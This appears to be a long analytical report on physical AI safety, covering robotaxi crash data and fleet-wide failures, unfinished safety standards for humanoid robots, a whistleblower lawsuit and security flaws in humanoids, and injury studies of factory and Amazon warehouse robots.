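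Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also say that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped, and that the worst crashes are too rare to measure. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare death rates reliably. Its cars have also driven very little in snow. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets they use now, but it is much weaker for other places and for events that happen once in several years.

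### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). The software could make a car slow down or stop for the bus and then drive past it.

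Waymo said it had updated every affected car by 17 November, before it filed the recall, but the school bus incidents continued. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the repair, covering 2,895 cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update, although the total is not public. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

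The update may have helped somewhat. NHTSA's count covers a longer period after the update than before it, and Waymo was driving more miles by then, so most incidents could have occurred after the update even if each car had improved. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. But the update did not end the problem, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether it was adequate.

This shared fault hardly affects the crash figures. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. A car that has illegally passed a hundred school buses without hitting anyone could still hit a child the next time.

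### What Tesla and Baidu disclose

Tesla and Baidu are expanding driverless services too, but outsiders know far less about their safety.

| Operator | Cars | Driverless distance | Missing for a fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 3,900, November 2026 | 271.3 million miles to June 2026 | Enough miles to compare deaths |
| Tesla | About 1,000, October 2026 | No figure comparable to Waymo's | Miles without a human driver |
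| Baidu's Apollo Go | More than 1,000 in 2025 | About 150 million miles to mid-2026 | Crash counts and a human benchmark |

Waymo's fleet size is an estimate based on St-Pierre's statement that NHTSA's review covers almost three quarters of the company's cars. NHTSA estimated the size of Tesla's fleet in its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a review of a petition about speeding in school zones. The petition relies on three videos from social media and mentions no crashes.

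Tesla's small fleet of purpose-built Cybercabs had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of them happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board.

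Calculating a fair rate for these crashes requires knowing how many driverless miles the cars covered. Four crashes in those two months would be four per million miles if the cars covered a million miles, but 40 per million if they covered 100,000. Even with the mileage known, the rate would include many minor contacts, which count as crashes in federal reports. IIHS judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes it reviewed were serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police.

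Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's robotaxi crashes are rising faster than its miles. The title goes further than the evidence allows, since IIHS found in July that Waymo was the only company volunteering its driverless mileage. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* works around the missing mileage by comparing the types of crash each operator has, but acknowledges that this method cannot show how often any operator crashes.

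Baidu, by contrast, reports how far its robotaxis drive but does not appear to have published crash data comparable to Waymo's. In November 2026, its chief executive, Robin Li, said that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times better than that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). This may be true, but nobody can check it without knowing which crashes Baidu counted and which human drivers it used for comparison.

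Apollo Go operates in 28 cities and has been expanding abroad. In August, Uber began offering Apollo Go's driverless cars to passengers in Dubai (Leggett, 2026, *Uber launches Baidu’s fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai*).

### When many cars stop at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic across Wuhan, China. 凤凰网 puts the number at 80 to 100, many of them on ring roads, while the AI Incident Database records at least 100. Several other vehicles rear-ended stopped cars. Police reported no injuries.

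The cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, according to 凤凰网. That triggered a "minimal risk" response, which stops a car when it may not be able to drive safely. Stopping is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but it creates new dangers when dozens of cars stop on an elevated road.

The emergency arrangements also failed for some passengers. One spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, unable to get help through the car's SOS button or its screen, until traffic police arrived. FintecDaily (2026) reports that another reached customer service within seconds, opened the door and walked away. The difference may be partly due to how many people were calling at once.

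Waymo had a similar failure on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily describes this as the same minimal-risk response. Waymo later explained that its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

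Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars that each need help once every five hours, and each request takes a staff member one minute. Ten people can answer 600 requests an hour, three times the normal demand of 200. In a blackout, each car needs help after every 15 minutes of driving, even though none has broken down. The ten people can still answer only 600 requests an hour, so once a backlog has built up, each car drives for 15 minutes and then waits for about 85.

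Cruise's crash, the Wuhan stoppage and the San Francisco power cut all involved a response meant to make the car safe. Cruise's car should have stayed still, while the cars in Wuhan would have been safer at the side of the road. Because no single response suits every emergency, the car has to assess its situation well enough to choose the right one, even without a connection.

### Why crash rates miss shared faults

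A crash rate divides crashes by distance, so one bad evening barely changes the rate of a fleet that has driven a long way. Apollo Go has driven 240 million kilometres without a driver. If the Wuhan stoppage caused ten collisions, it would add only 0.04 crashes per million kilometres to the company's average. Blocked ambulances and stranded passengers would not affect the rate, because it counts only crashes.

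Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles of driving also give false confidence about city-wide emergencies, because only a few days of that driving took place during one. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals as if crashes were independent, which is reasonable for everyday collisions. But when 4,000 cars with the same software meet the same blackout, they provide only one test of how the system copes.

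The danger grows with the fleet even if the crash rate doesn't. Suppose a fault disables every car and crews have to restart them by hand, at 50 an hour. With 100 cars, the last one waits two hours and the average wait is one hour, so they block the roads for 100 car-hours. With 1,000 cars, the last one waits 20 hours and the total is 10,000 car-hours. A fleet ten times as large causes 100 times as much obstruction unless the operator hires more crews. An operator that can restart its cars remotely avoids most of this obstruction, unless the fault is in the remote connection.

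Crash counts alone can overstate the risk of a growing fleet. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as it added cars, while its crash rate per mile fell. Regulators need the rate to judge everyday driving, but they also need to know how many cars depend on the same software, servers and staff. Staged software updates would reduce part of the risk from this shared dependence, because a new fault would reach only some of the cars at first. Drills that cut the data link or simulate a blackout would reveal other faults before a real emergency.

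### Permits, reports and suspensions

California's permit system stopped Cruise about three weeks after the crash. Until then, cars with the same crash-response software kept carrying passengers. Regulators relied on Cruise to tell them what had happened, and it left out the most important fact, that its car had dragged the woman. By the test for corner-cutting, Cruise skipped a required step when it did not fully report the dragging. The omission came after the woman was injured, but it prolonged the risk to other people.

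Incident reports have been more useful as evidence about Waymo's safety than for getting faults fixed. IIHS used federal crash reports to check the company's claims, and videos and school records revealed the school-bus fault, but the recall left part of that fault in place for up to a year. NHTSA did not take the cars off the road, and the crash data partly support that choice. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would, so a full suspension could cause more injuries than it prevented if passengers returned to human-driven cars. If the repair proves inadequate, keeping the cars away from schools when buses are running would be better than a full suspension.

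Tesla has faced less public scrutiny of its robotaxis so far. NHTSA is still deciding whether to open the investigation requested in the school-zone petition. A rule requiring every operator to report its driverless miles would cost little and would show whether Tesla's early crashes are unusual. The public crash records for Tesla's driver-assistance systems also have gaps, due to redactions described in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026).

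Apollo Go stopped offering rides in Wuhan the day after the stoppage. City officials began an investigation and promised to publish the results. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China also suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months and restored it in July. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) describes residents who wanted the service back. Apollo Go returned in August, mostly in suburban districts with simpler traffic.

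A draft of China's mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving, completed in June, addresses the fault by requiring a car's own system to keep controlling it sensibly if the car loses its connection or remote help fails. This appears to be the standard that China issued in August. Such a rule is better than a suspension alone, because it also applies to Apollo Go's rivals, such as WeRide and Pony.ai, whose cars might have the same weakness.

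It is harder to say whether Baidu cut corners. No mandatory national standard required its cars to handle a loss of cloud connection, and its internal tests are not public. Competition may have contributed. 凤凰网 reports that managers of the robotaxi business had been pursuing test mileage and permits, then shifted their focus to profit after the stoppage. The earlier goals rewarded expansion, but they do not prove that anyone skipped a test to expand. As of early September, Baidu had not published the exact cause or explained what it had changed, so other operators could not learn from the details.

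## Humanoid robots sold before their safety standards exist

A robotaxi that loses its connection can at least stand still. A humanoid, a robot shaped roughly like a person, usually walks on two legs and stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls over if someone cuts the power. Counterpoint Research expects companies to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), but the international safety standards for them are still unfinished.

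### Why a walking robot is hard to make safe

An ordinary factory arm is bolted to the floor. When a worker presses the emergency button, the motors lose power, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. A humanoid has to keep its balance, so it can fall when its power is cut. If a 60-kilogram robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 470 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram sack dropped from 4.8 metres. It could kneel before switching off, but that requires a working computer, battery and motors, and one of these may have caused the emergency.

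A fence solves most of the safety problem for a fixed arm because engineers know exactly how far it can reach, but a humanoid can walk around. Safety engineers often assume that a person approaches a machine at 1.6 metres a second. An arm that detects the person and stops within half a second therefore needs at least 0.8 metres of clearance. A humanoid that takes two seconds to stop by kneeling needs at least 3.2 metres, plus any distance it walks in the meantime. Few shop floors and almost no kitchens have that much room around every person.

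The software is also hard to check. Traditional machines use fixed safety logic, such as cutting the power whenever a gate opens. If a system has ten on-off inputs, engineers can test all 1,024 combinations. Many humanoids use learned controllers, which developers train on examples or simulated practice instead of programming rule by rule. These controllers' inputs include camera images and the positions of dozens of joints, so no one can test every combination.

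A common requirement for industrial safety functions is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence from use alone, a company would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 1,000 robots running continuously for 125 days. If an update changed the controller, the company might have to start again.

Engineers usually avoid this by adding a second, simpler system that can override the main one. The Italian company Generative Bionics is building a humanoid with independent safety controls of this kind, and its chief executive, Daniele Pucci, distinguishes a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case". But the usual way to override a machine is to cut its power, which could make a humanoid fall. A humanoid's backup system has to keep the robot balanced or lower it to the ground, which makes the backup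 more complicated and harder to check.

### What existing standards require

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. It has one part for the robot and another for its installation in a workplace. An updated American version adds a part on how to use the finished installation and emphasises risk assessment, according to The Robot Report. In a risk assessment, a company lists the ways a machine could hurt someone, judges how likely and how serious each is, and reduces the risks before anyone works near it.

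The American update also includes guidance on cybersecurity and on robots that share a workspace with people (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). It uses the term "monitored standstill" for a state in which a robot stays powered on while a safety system checks that it does not move. This works well for a robot arm, but a humanoid has to sway and step a little to stay upright, so the safety system would have to distinguish balancing from the start of a dangerous movement.

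Other standards leave gaps too. *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from the British trade body MTA about a proposed new standard, lists them, and ISO describes a similar exclusion in its draft for ordinary mobile robots.

| Standard | What it covers | Why it does not cover a walking robot at work |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Does not address the risks of moving around |
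| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes robots that must balance |
| ISO draft for industrial mobile robots | Robots that travel around workplaces | Excludes robots that must balance |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Does not apply to industrial workplaces |

A careful company can still apply much of ISO 10218 to a humanoid, for example by carrying out a risk assessment or putting up a fence. In his slides *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International argues that this is not enough, because the existing rules assume static, isolated machines and do not address balance, untrained users, or the emotional influence of a machine that looks human.

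### What ISO 25785-1 would add

ISO 25785-1 is the planned standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers robots with legs or wheels and any number of arms. ISO says it deals with all significant hazards that arise when people use such a robot as intended or misuse it in ways the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. A separate second part will cover installing these robots in workplaces.

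The working group wants to specify safe outcomes and let each manufacturer choose how to achieve them, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a component supplier that belongs to the group. This approach makes sense for a technology that changes every few months. But an outcome such as "the robot must not injure anyone when it loses balance" is only useful if there is an agreed test for it.

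Work on safety standards for humanoid robots began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. Werner's *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* describes a meeting of 40 to 50 experts in Barcelona. By June 2026 the text had become a committee draft, which the experts' own committee reviews before ISO's wider membership comments and votes. In early December 2026, the standards were still in development.

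Even if shipments stayed at 50,000 a year, companies would sell about 125,000 humanoids between the start of 2026 and the middle of 2028. Manufacturers could improve the software in those robots later but could not easily add missing brakes or sensors.

Even when finished, the standard will not cover many of the robots that worry people most. It applies only to workplaces that the public cannot freely enter, so it excludes homes, shops and streets. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under a human operator's control. A fully remote-controlled humanoid sold as a household servant would be excluded for both reasons.

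For home robots, ISO is revising ISO 13482 to cover more types of service robots, according to Exponent, an engineering consultancy involved in the revision. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed revision covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses but sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, considers these omissions a serious problem. The lack of limits and test methods is the stronger part of the criticism, because enforcement depends on governments and customers, not ISO. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, due to apply fully from January 2027, will give authorities there a legal basis to act against unsafe robots before ISO finishes its work.

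### A crowded and cheap market

In November 2025, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. The agency warned of a bubble and of a flood of nearly identical robots that could crowd out research. Choi and colleagues found that firms are more likely to release products too early when their technologies are similar, so the similarity between robots is also a safety concern. If a bubble bursts, companies that go bankrupt also cannot repair the software in robots they have already sold.

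Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside protective cages within 18 months. Koetsier has also reported a 432% increase in shipments, a Chinese market share of 95%, and a humanoid that costs $3,555. By comparison, the basic version of Unitree's G1, a popular Chinese humanoid, costs about $13,500, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026).

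Low prices make it harder to pay for safety equipment. If a set of touch sensors cost $2,000, it would add 15% to the price of a G1 but 56% to the price of the $3,555 robot. However, Koetsier calls the cheaper robot slow and basic. Halving the speed of a moving arm cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, so a weak, slow robot may be less dangerous than an expensive one with good sensors.

The shipment figures overstate how many humanoids work among ordinary employees. Universities, research institutions and individual developers bought 74% of the humanoids that Unitree sold in 2025. This partly supports The Robot Report's forecast that companies could not deploy humanoids in volume before 2027, whatever investors wanted. The forecast drew on *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), by a group at the engineering association IEEE. Prather expected the standards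 to take another 18 to 36 months. Manufacturers began selling humanoids before the standards were ready, but most factories seem to have waited for the standards.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most detailed accusation of corner-cutting is against Figure AI, a Californian company that wants to sell humanoid robots for workplaces and homes. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued it on 21 November 2025, two months after a funding round valued it at $39 billion. According to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025), that valuation was 15 times the company's value in early 2024.

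Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes Gruendel's complaint against Figure. Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his plan to fix this but told him they disliked written product requirements. When Adcock asked in early 2025 what it would take to put the robots in homes, Gruendel wrote a second plan. Adcock allegedly skipped the meeting about it and ignored a shorter version. Gruendel also alleges that Figure showed investors a fairly thorough safety plan and then weakened it.

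In July 2025, Gruendel measured how hard the robot could hit. By his account, the force was twenty times the threshold of pain and more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He warned Adcock and Edelberg and asked them to act immediately to keep staff away from the robots. In another incident, a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator door, leaving a gash about six millimetres deep and narrowly missing an employee beside it. Gruendel says that Figure started work on an emergency stop for the area, then largely abandoned it, and dropped another safety feature because someone disliked how it looked. Figure fired him in September.

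Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and calls the claims "falsehoods" that it will discredit in court. No ruling on the claims appears to have been published by early December 2026.

Gruendel stands to gain from winning, so his account needs checking, but much of it is specific enough to check. Figure's records should contain the test results and his messages to executives, and the existence of the damaged door can also be checked. The $10,000 raise that Gruendel says he received the day after the impact test casts some doubt on the claim of poor performance. In Figure's favor, Kalil notes in *Skull-Cracking Force* that Gruendel praised the company's approach to safety in a June 2025 post. But the post predates the July test, and an employee's public praise of an employer is weak evidence either way.

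Many machines can fracture a skull, and factories use them safely by keeping people out of reach or limiting the machines' speed, so the force measurement alone does not prove that Figure was careless. The more serious allegation is that people worked beside the robot without a reliable way to stop it or a risk assessment, which is an established step for industrial robots.

Unlike most suspected cases of corner-cutting, this one also has some direct evidence of motive. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Gruendel blames the rejection of several of his proposals on the company's goal of getting a humanoid to market quickly. An executive allegedly told him that Adcock "would shoot us" if they followed Gruendel's safety requirements. Internal messages that mention rivals or a launch date would strengthen this evidence.

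### Security flaws in Unitree's robots

A humanoid is also a computer with cameras, microphones and motors, and someone who takes control of it can turn off its protections. The best-documented security flaws are in Unitree robots. In April 2025, after researchers found a backdoor in an older robot dog, the company said its newer models, including its humanoids, had a more secure design and were unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). In September, researchers published a different flaw that affected the newer models.

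Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and two of its robot dogs. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that a compromised robot could then attack others nearby without human help. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. After they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them to customers. A year later, Humanoid Guide reported that independent researchers had still not documented a public fix.

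Unitree's models shared this flaw because they all use software derived from the same original code, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. The entry rates the flaw's severity as high.

In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more flaws in the G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an attacker could use them to disable collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 40 kilograms. Laflamme showed that one robot could infect another but tested only two, so nobody knows how far an attack would spread in practice. Unitree responded much better this time. It fixed the part of the problem on its own servers within about two months, paid Laflamme $5,000 and earned his praise. The remaining flaws are in the robot's own software, which takes longer to repair.

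Owners can reduce the danger by turning off Bluetooth and keeping the robot on an isolated network. ZHAW, a Swiss university, still considered its research humanoid secure after the 2025 disclosure, and its robotics expert described the attacker as someone in the same room. Shops and hotel lobbies can't control who enters the way a laboratory can. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* adds that an attacker could use a compromised robot to break into other systems on the same network. Researchers at Alias Robotics say that the G1 sends audio, video and location data to servers in China without telling its owner. Unitree denies collecting private data without permission, and no independent audit has settled the matter.

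No one has reported an injury from these flaws, and there is little evidence that competition caused them. Makris could not tell whether Unitree introduced such weaknesses on purpose or through "sloppy development". Unitree omitted standard protections, such as a proper check on who was connecting to the robot, and low prices may have left less money for security. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of Alias Robotics, says researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and available. More expensive humanoids may have similar flaws that fewer people have looked for.

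The American government responded on grounds of national security. The Pentagon linked Unitree to Chinese military technology in June 2026, and in July the Federal Communications Commission added it to a list of companies it considers a security risk. These measures may reduce future American purchases, but they do not repair robots already in use.

### Why the injury record says little

Outsiders learned about the punched refrigerator only because Gruendel sued. Gizmodo's account of the complaint mentions no injured worker. If Figure had no system for recording near misses, as he alleges, even its managers could not know how many there were. Other makers also have little reason to publish such incidents, and an injury count would be hard to interpret without knowing how many hours the robots had worked near people. Public reports are not enough to tell whether humanoids hurt people often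 or rarely. Injury statistics for conventional factory robots can't substitute for this data, because most of those machines stay in one place.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, softening contact and handling falls or broken parts. Fewer covered cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions such as users' trust. The review also found that research was slow to adopt important safety standards.

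The neglected subjects also affect physical safety. A robot's collision avoidance is useless if an attacker can switch it off, and a laboratory method for softening falls helps customers only when a standard or a buyer requires it. The number of papers on a subject doesn't measure how dangerous it is, but the Unitree flaws suggest that cybersecurity deserved more attention.

### Companies and buyers that wait for proof

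Most of this evidence concerns robots in laboratories or inside their makers' own buildings. Many companies still keep working humanoids behind barriers, which protects people even when the controller is unreliable. But barriers also remove much of the reason to buy a humanoid, whose main advantage is being able to work in places built for people. Competition will therefore pressure companies to remove the barriers.

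Some developers are moving more slowly than the market seems to demand. Generative Bionics is covering its robot with a skin that detects force, pressure, contact, temperature and nearby objects, which helps when a camera's view is blocked. It plans its first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027 and a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030, when ISO's standard should be available. The company has yet to prove that its design works, but its timetable shows that developers can compete without launching early.

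*Standards and Regulations*, from the trade site Robot Today, describes China as the only country with a complete national standard for humanoids, HEIS 2026. According to the site, the Chinese standard certifies a robot's intelligence, while North American rules certify the workplace where a robot operates. Both are useful, but a robot that understands instructions perfectly can still fall on someone. Makers may also have to pass two sets of tests to sell in both markets, which would be hardest on small companies.

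Industrial buyers have some power to demand proof of safety. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* identifies missing safety rules and technical standards as one of the most often cited barriers to large-scale adoption. Customers who use two-legged robots currently bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls, so a factory owner has good reason to wait for a certified product. Makers also have a commercial reason to want a demanding standard, because it would open a market now mostly closed to them.

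The same pressure is weaker in homes. A car factory can employ a safety engineer to inspect a robot, but a family will mostly see a demonstration video, which Koetsier points out was filmed under ideal conditions. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies AI training data, told Koetsier that homes are much harder for robots than factories because of children, pets, clutter and changing light. Cass estimates that humanoid makers are about ten years behind self-driving car companies in collecting and learning from failures. That estimate helps sell iMerit's services, but the comparison is fair. Waymo can support its safety claims with hundreds of millions of miles driven, while no humanoid maker has published a comparable record of hours spent among people.

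## Robots in warehouses and factories

Unlike humanoids, ordinary industrial robots have a long record of working near people. On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts at the Ford casting plant where he worked in Flat Rock, Michigan. The arm of a one-ton retrieval robot struck and killed him, the first recorded death caused by a robot in the United States. In 1983 a jury ordered the robot's maker to pay his family $10 million. The first American safety standard for industrial robots followed in 1986, and the international standard, ISO 10218, in 1992. Both relied heavily on keeping people out of a working robot's reach.

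US records list 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year, compared with about 5,000 fatal workplace injuries of all kinds annually. Mobile robots are harder to fence off than stationary ones. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes a driverless forklift that killed a worker at a water-bottling company in Washington State, even though such vehicles have safety sensors.

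A count of deaths leaves out the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work. To estimate those, researchers have to compare places with more and fewer robots.

### Fewer injuries in factories

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) uses injury records that OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, collected from about 80,000 workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011. The records did not state which workplaces had robots, so the researchers estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries in 1990 and the national growth of robots in each industry. For example, an area with many car factories counted as more exposed when carmakers across the country bought more robots.

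American companies might have bought robots for reasons that also affected injuries, such as a rise in orders. To reduce this problem, Gihleb and colleagues used robot adoption in the same industries in nine European countries to isolate the growth in robot use that came from better technology. They estimated the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots, which in the United States was 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers. They also followed 6,228 people in Germany from 1994 to 2016.

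| Outcome | Change with one standard deviation more robots |
|---|---|
| US, all recorded injuries | 16% fewer |
| US, all recorded injuries in manufacturing | 28% fewer |
| US, injuries leading to time off, lighter duties or a transfer | 20% fewer |
| US, injuries leading to time off | No clear change |
| US, deaths from drug or alcohol abuse | 10.5% more |
| US, days of poor mental health | 14.9% more |
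| US, suicides | No clear change |
| Germany, people with a disability | 5% fewer |
| Germany, people in very physical jobs | 4% fewer |
| Germany, satisfaction with work and life | No clear change |

The 16% reduction is about 1.2 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 1.8. It came from manufacturing, where most of the robots were. Before the robots arrived, injury rates were not falling faster in the areas that later got more of them, which supports the idea that robots caused the decline. The growth in robots over those years was much smaller than one standard deviation, and its estimated effect was about 0.3 fewer injuries per 100 workers.

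Injuries serious enough to keep people off work did not clearly fall, so the reduction was mainly in injuries that led to lighter duties or only needed treatment. But employers may report time off unreliably, so some researchers avoid that measure.

The increases in drug and alcohol deaths and in poor mental health are for the whole population of an exposed area, including people who never worked near a robot. Gihleb and colleagues attribute them to pressure on jobs, because robots had reduced wages and employment in those areas. In Germany, growth in service jobs largely made up for lost factory jobs, and the study found no clear effect on mental health. The harm therefore seems to depend on how robots affect jobs. But the German evidence is weaker, because the survey did not record causes of death and another study using similar German data found a decline in mental health.

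### Amazon's robots and two kinds of injury

Amazon had more than a million warehouse robots by October 2026 and employs over 1.5 million people, according to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). In many of its conventional warehouses, workers walk along the shelves to find each item, while in a robotic warehouse, machines bring tall containers of goods to a workstation, where a worker takes out one item after another.

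Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones in robotic warehouses. The data covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains that a severe injury, such as a broken bone, causes missed work, while a non-severe one, such as a strain from repeated movements, often leads to lighter duties but no missed days.

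The effect on total injuries depends on how common each kind was beforehand. A warehouse with 100 severe and 100 non-severe injuries would end up with 237 in total. The total would fall only if severe injuries had been nearly twice as common as non-severe ones. At Amazon, non-severe injuries are very common. The Nation (2024) reports that 5.1 injuries per 100 employees led to a job transfer there, compared with 1.6 at other companies' warehouses. Amazon replied that its competitors report injuries under different codes.

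Factory robots had mainly reduced lighter injuries, the kind that rose at Amazon. The difference may be that a welding robot takes over the repeated movement, while Amazon's robots take over the walking and much of the lifting but leave the reaching and grabbing to a person.

The worker at a robotic workstation has to work faster. George Mason University reports that workers at some robotic sites had to pick two to three times as many items as those at conventional ones. Carrier Management (2020), citing an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, gives quotas of about 100 items an hour at conventional sites and up to 400 at robotic ones. If a robotic workstation halved the strain of picking each item but tripled the number of items, the total strain would still be 50% higher.

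Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to this faster pace. The increase was sharpest around Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays, when orders surge but the robots stay the same. Busy periods also bring longer hours and new staff, so pace may not explain the whole increase. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts, in which workers at robotic sites called the job less physically exhausting but described monotony and burnout.

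Amazon decided which warehouses got robots, so warehouses with and without them may have differed in other ways. The working-paper version, *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023), used triple differences, which compares how gaps between groups change. This removes differences that stay constant, but it cannot remove every difference. For example, if robotic sites were better at finding light work for injured staff, some injuries would have been recorded as non-severe rather than severe even though staff were no safer.

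Different definitions also help explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. Reveal found higher injury rates at robotic sites in each of four years, according to the AI Incident Database. It counted an injury as serious if it led to time off or restricted duties, so its serious injuries included many that Burtch and colleagues called non-severe. OnLabor cites a union analysis that found the serious injury rate in 2019 was more than 54% higher at robotic sites than at other sites. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries overall and injuries causing time off. That could reflect real improvement, but the comparison is unadjusted, and warehouses for large, heavy goods would probably have more injuries with or without robots.

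### Amazon's studies of work pace

In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* after an 18-month investigation. The report describes automated systems that track warehouse workers and start disciplinary procedures against those who fall behind. Workers said they regularly skipped safety steps, such as using a ladder properly or asking for help with a heavy item, because following the rules would have made them too slow.

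The investigators also describe two internal studies. Project Soteria, which began in 2020, examined Amazon's temporary pandemic policies of not disciplining people for slow work and giving them more time off. The team found that both reduced injury risk and asked to keep them. Senior leaders refused, citing the danger of "negatively impacting rate/productivity and the ability to deliver on time to customers", and then told the team to look for ways to maximise productivity without increasing injuries. Two years later the team again found a link between speed and injuries and proposed a slower pace, which Amazon rejected.

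In 2021, Amazon's Project Elderwand looked for a safe limit on the repetitive movements made by workers who take items from shelves. *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, reports that the project found the risk of lower-back injury rises after 1,940 such movements in a ten-hour shift, an average of 194 an hour. If each item took one movement, someone picking 400 items an hour would reach the limit in less than five hours. Amazon tested how a limit would affect "customer experience" and decided not to adopt one.

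Amazon disputes this account. Its spokesperson said a second team had reviewed Project Soteria's methods and findings and judged them invalid, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. The Senate investigators say this second team suggested the injuries were due to workers' "frailty". Amazon also argues that speed doesn't cause injuries, because its injury rate has fallen as its deliveries have become faster.

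The rate did fall by more than a quarter from 2019 to 2023, as the committee's figures show:

| Year | Amazon, recordable injuries per 100 workers | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
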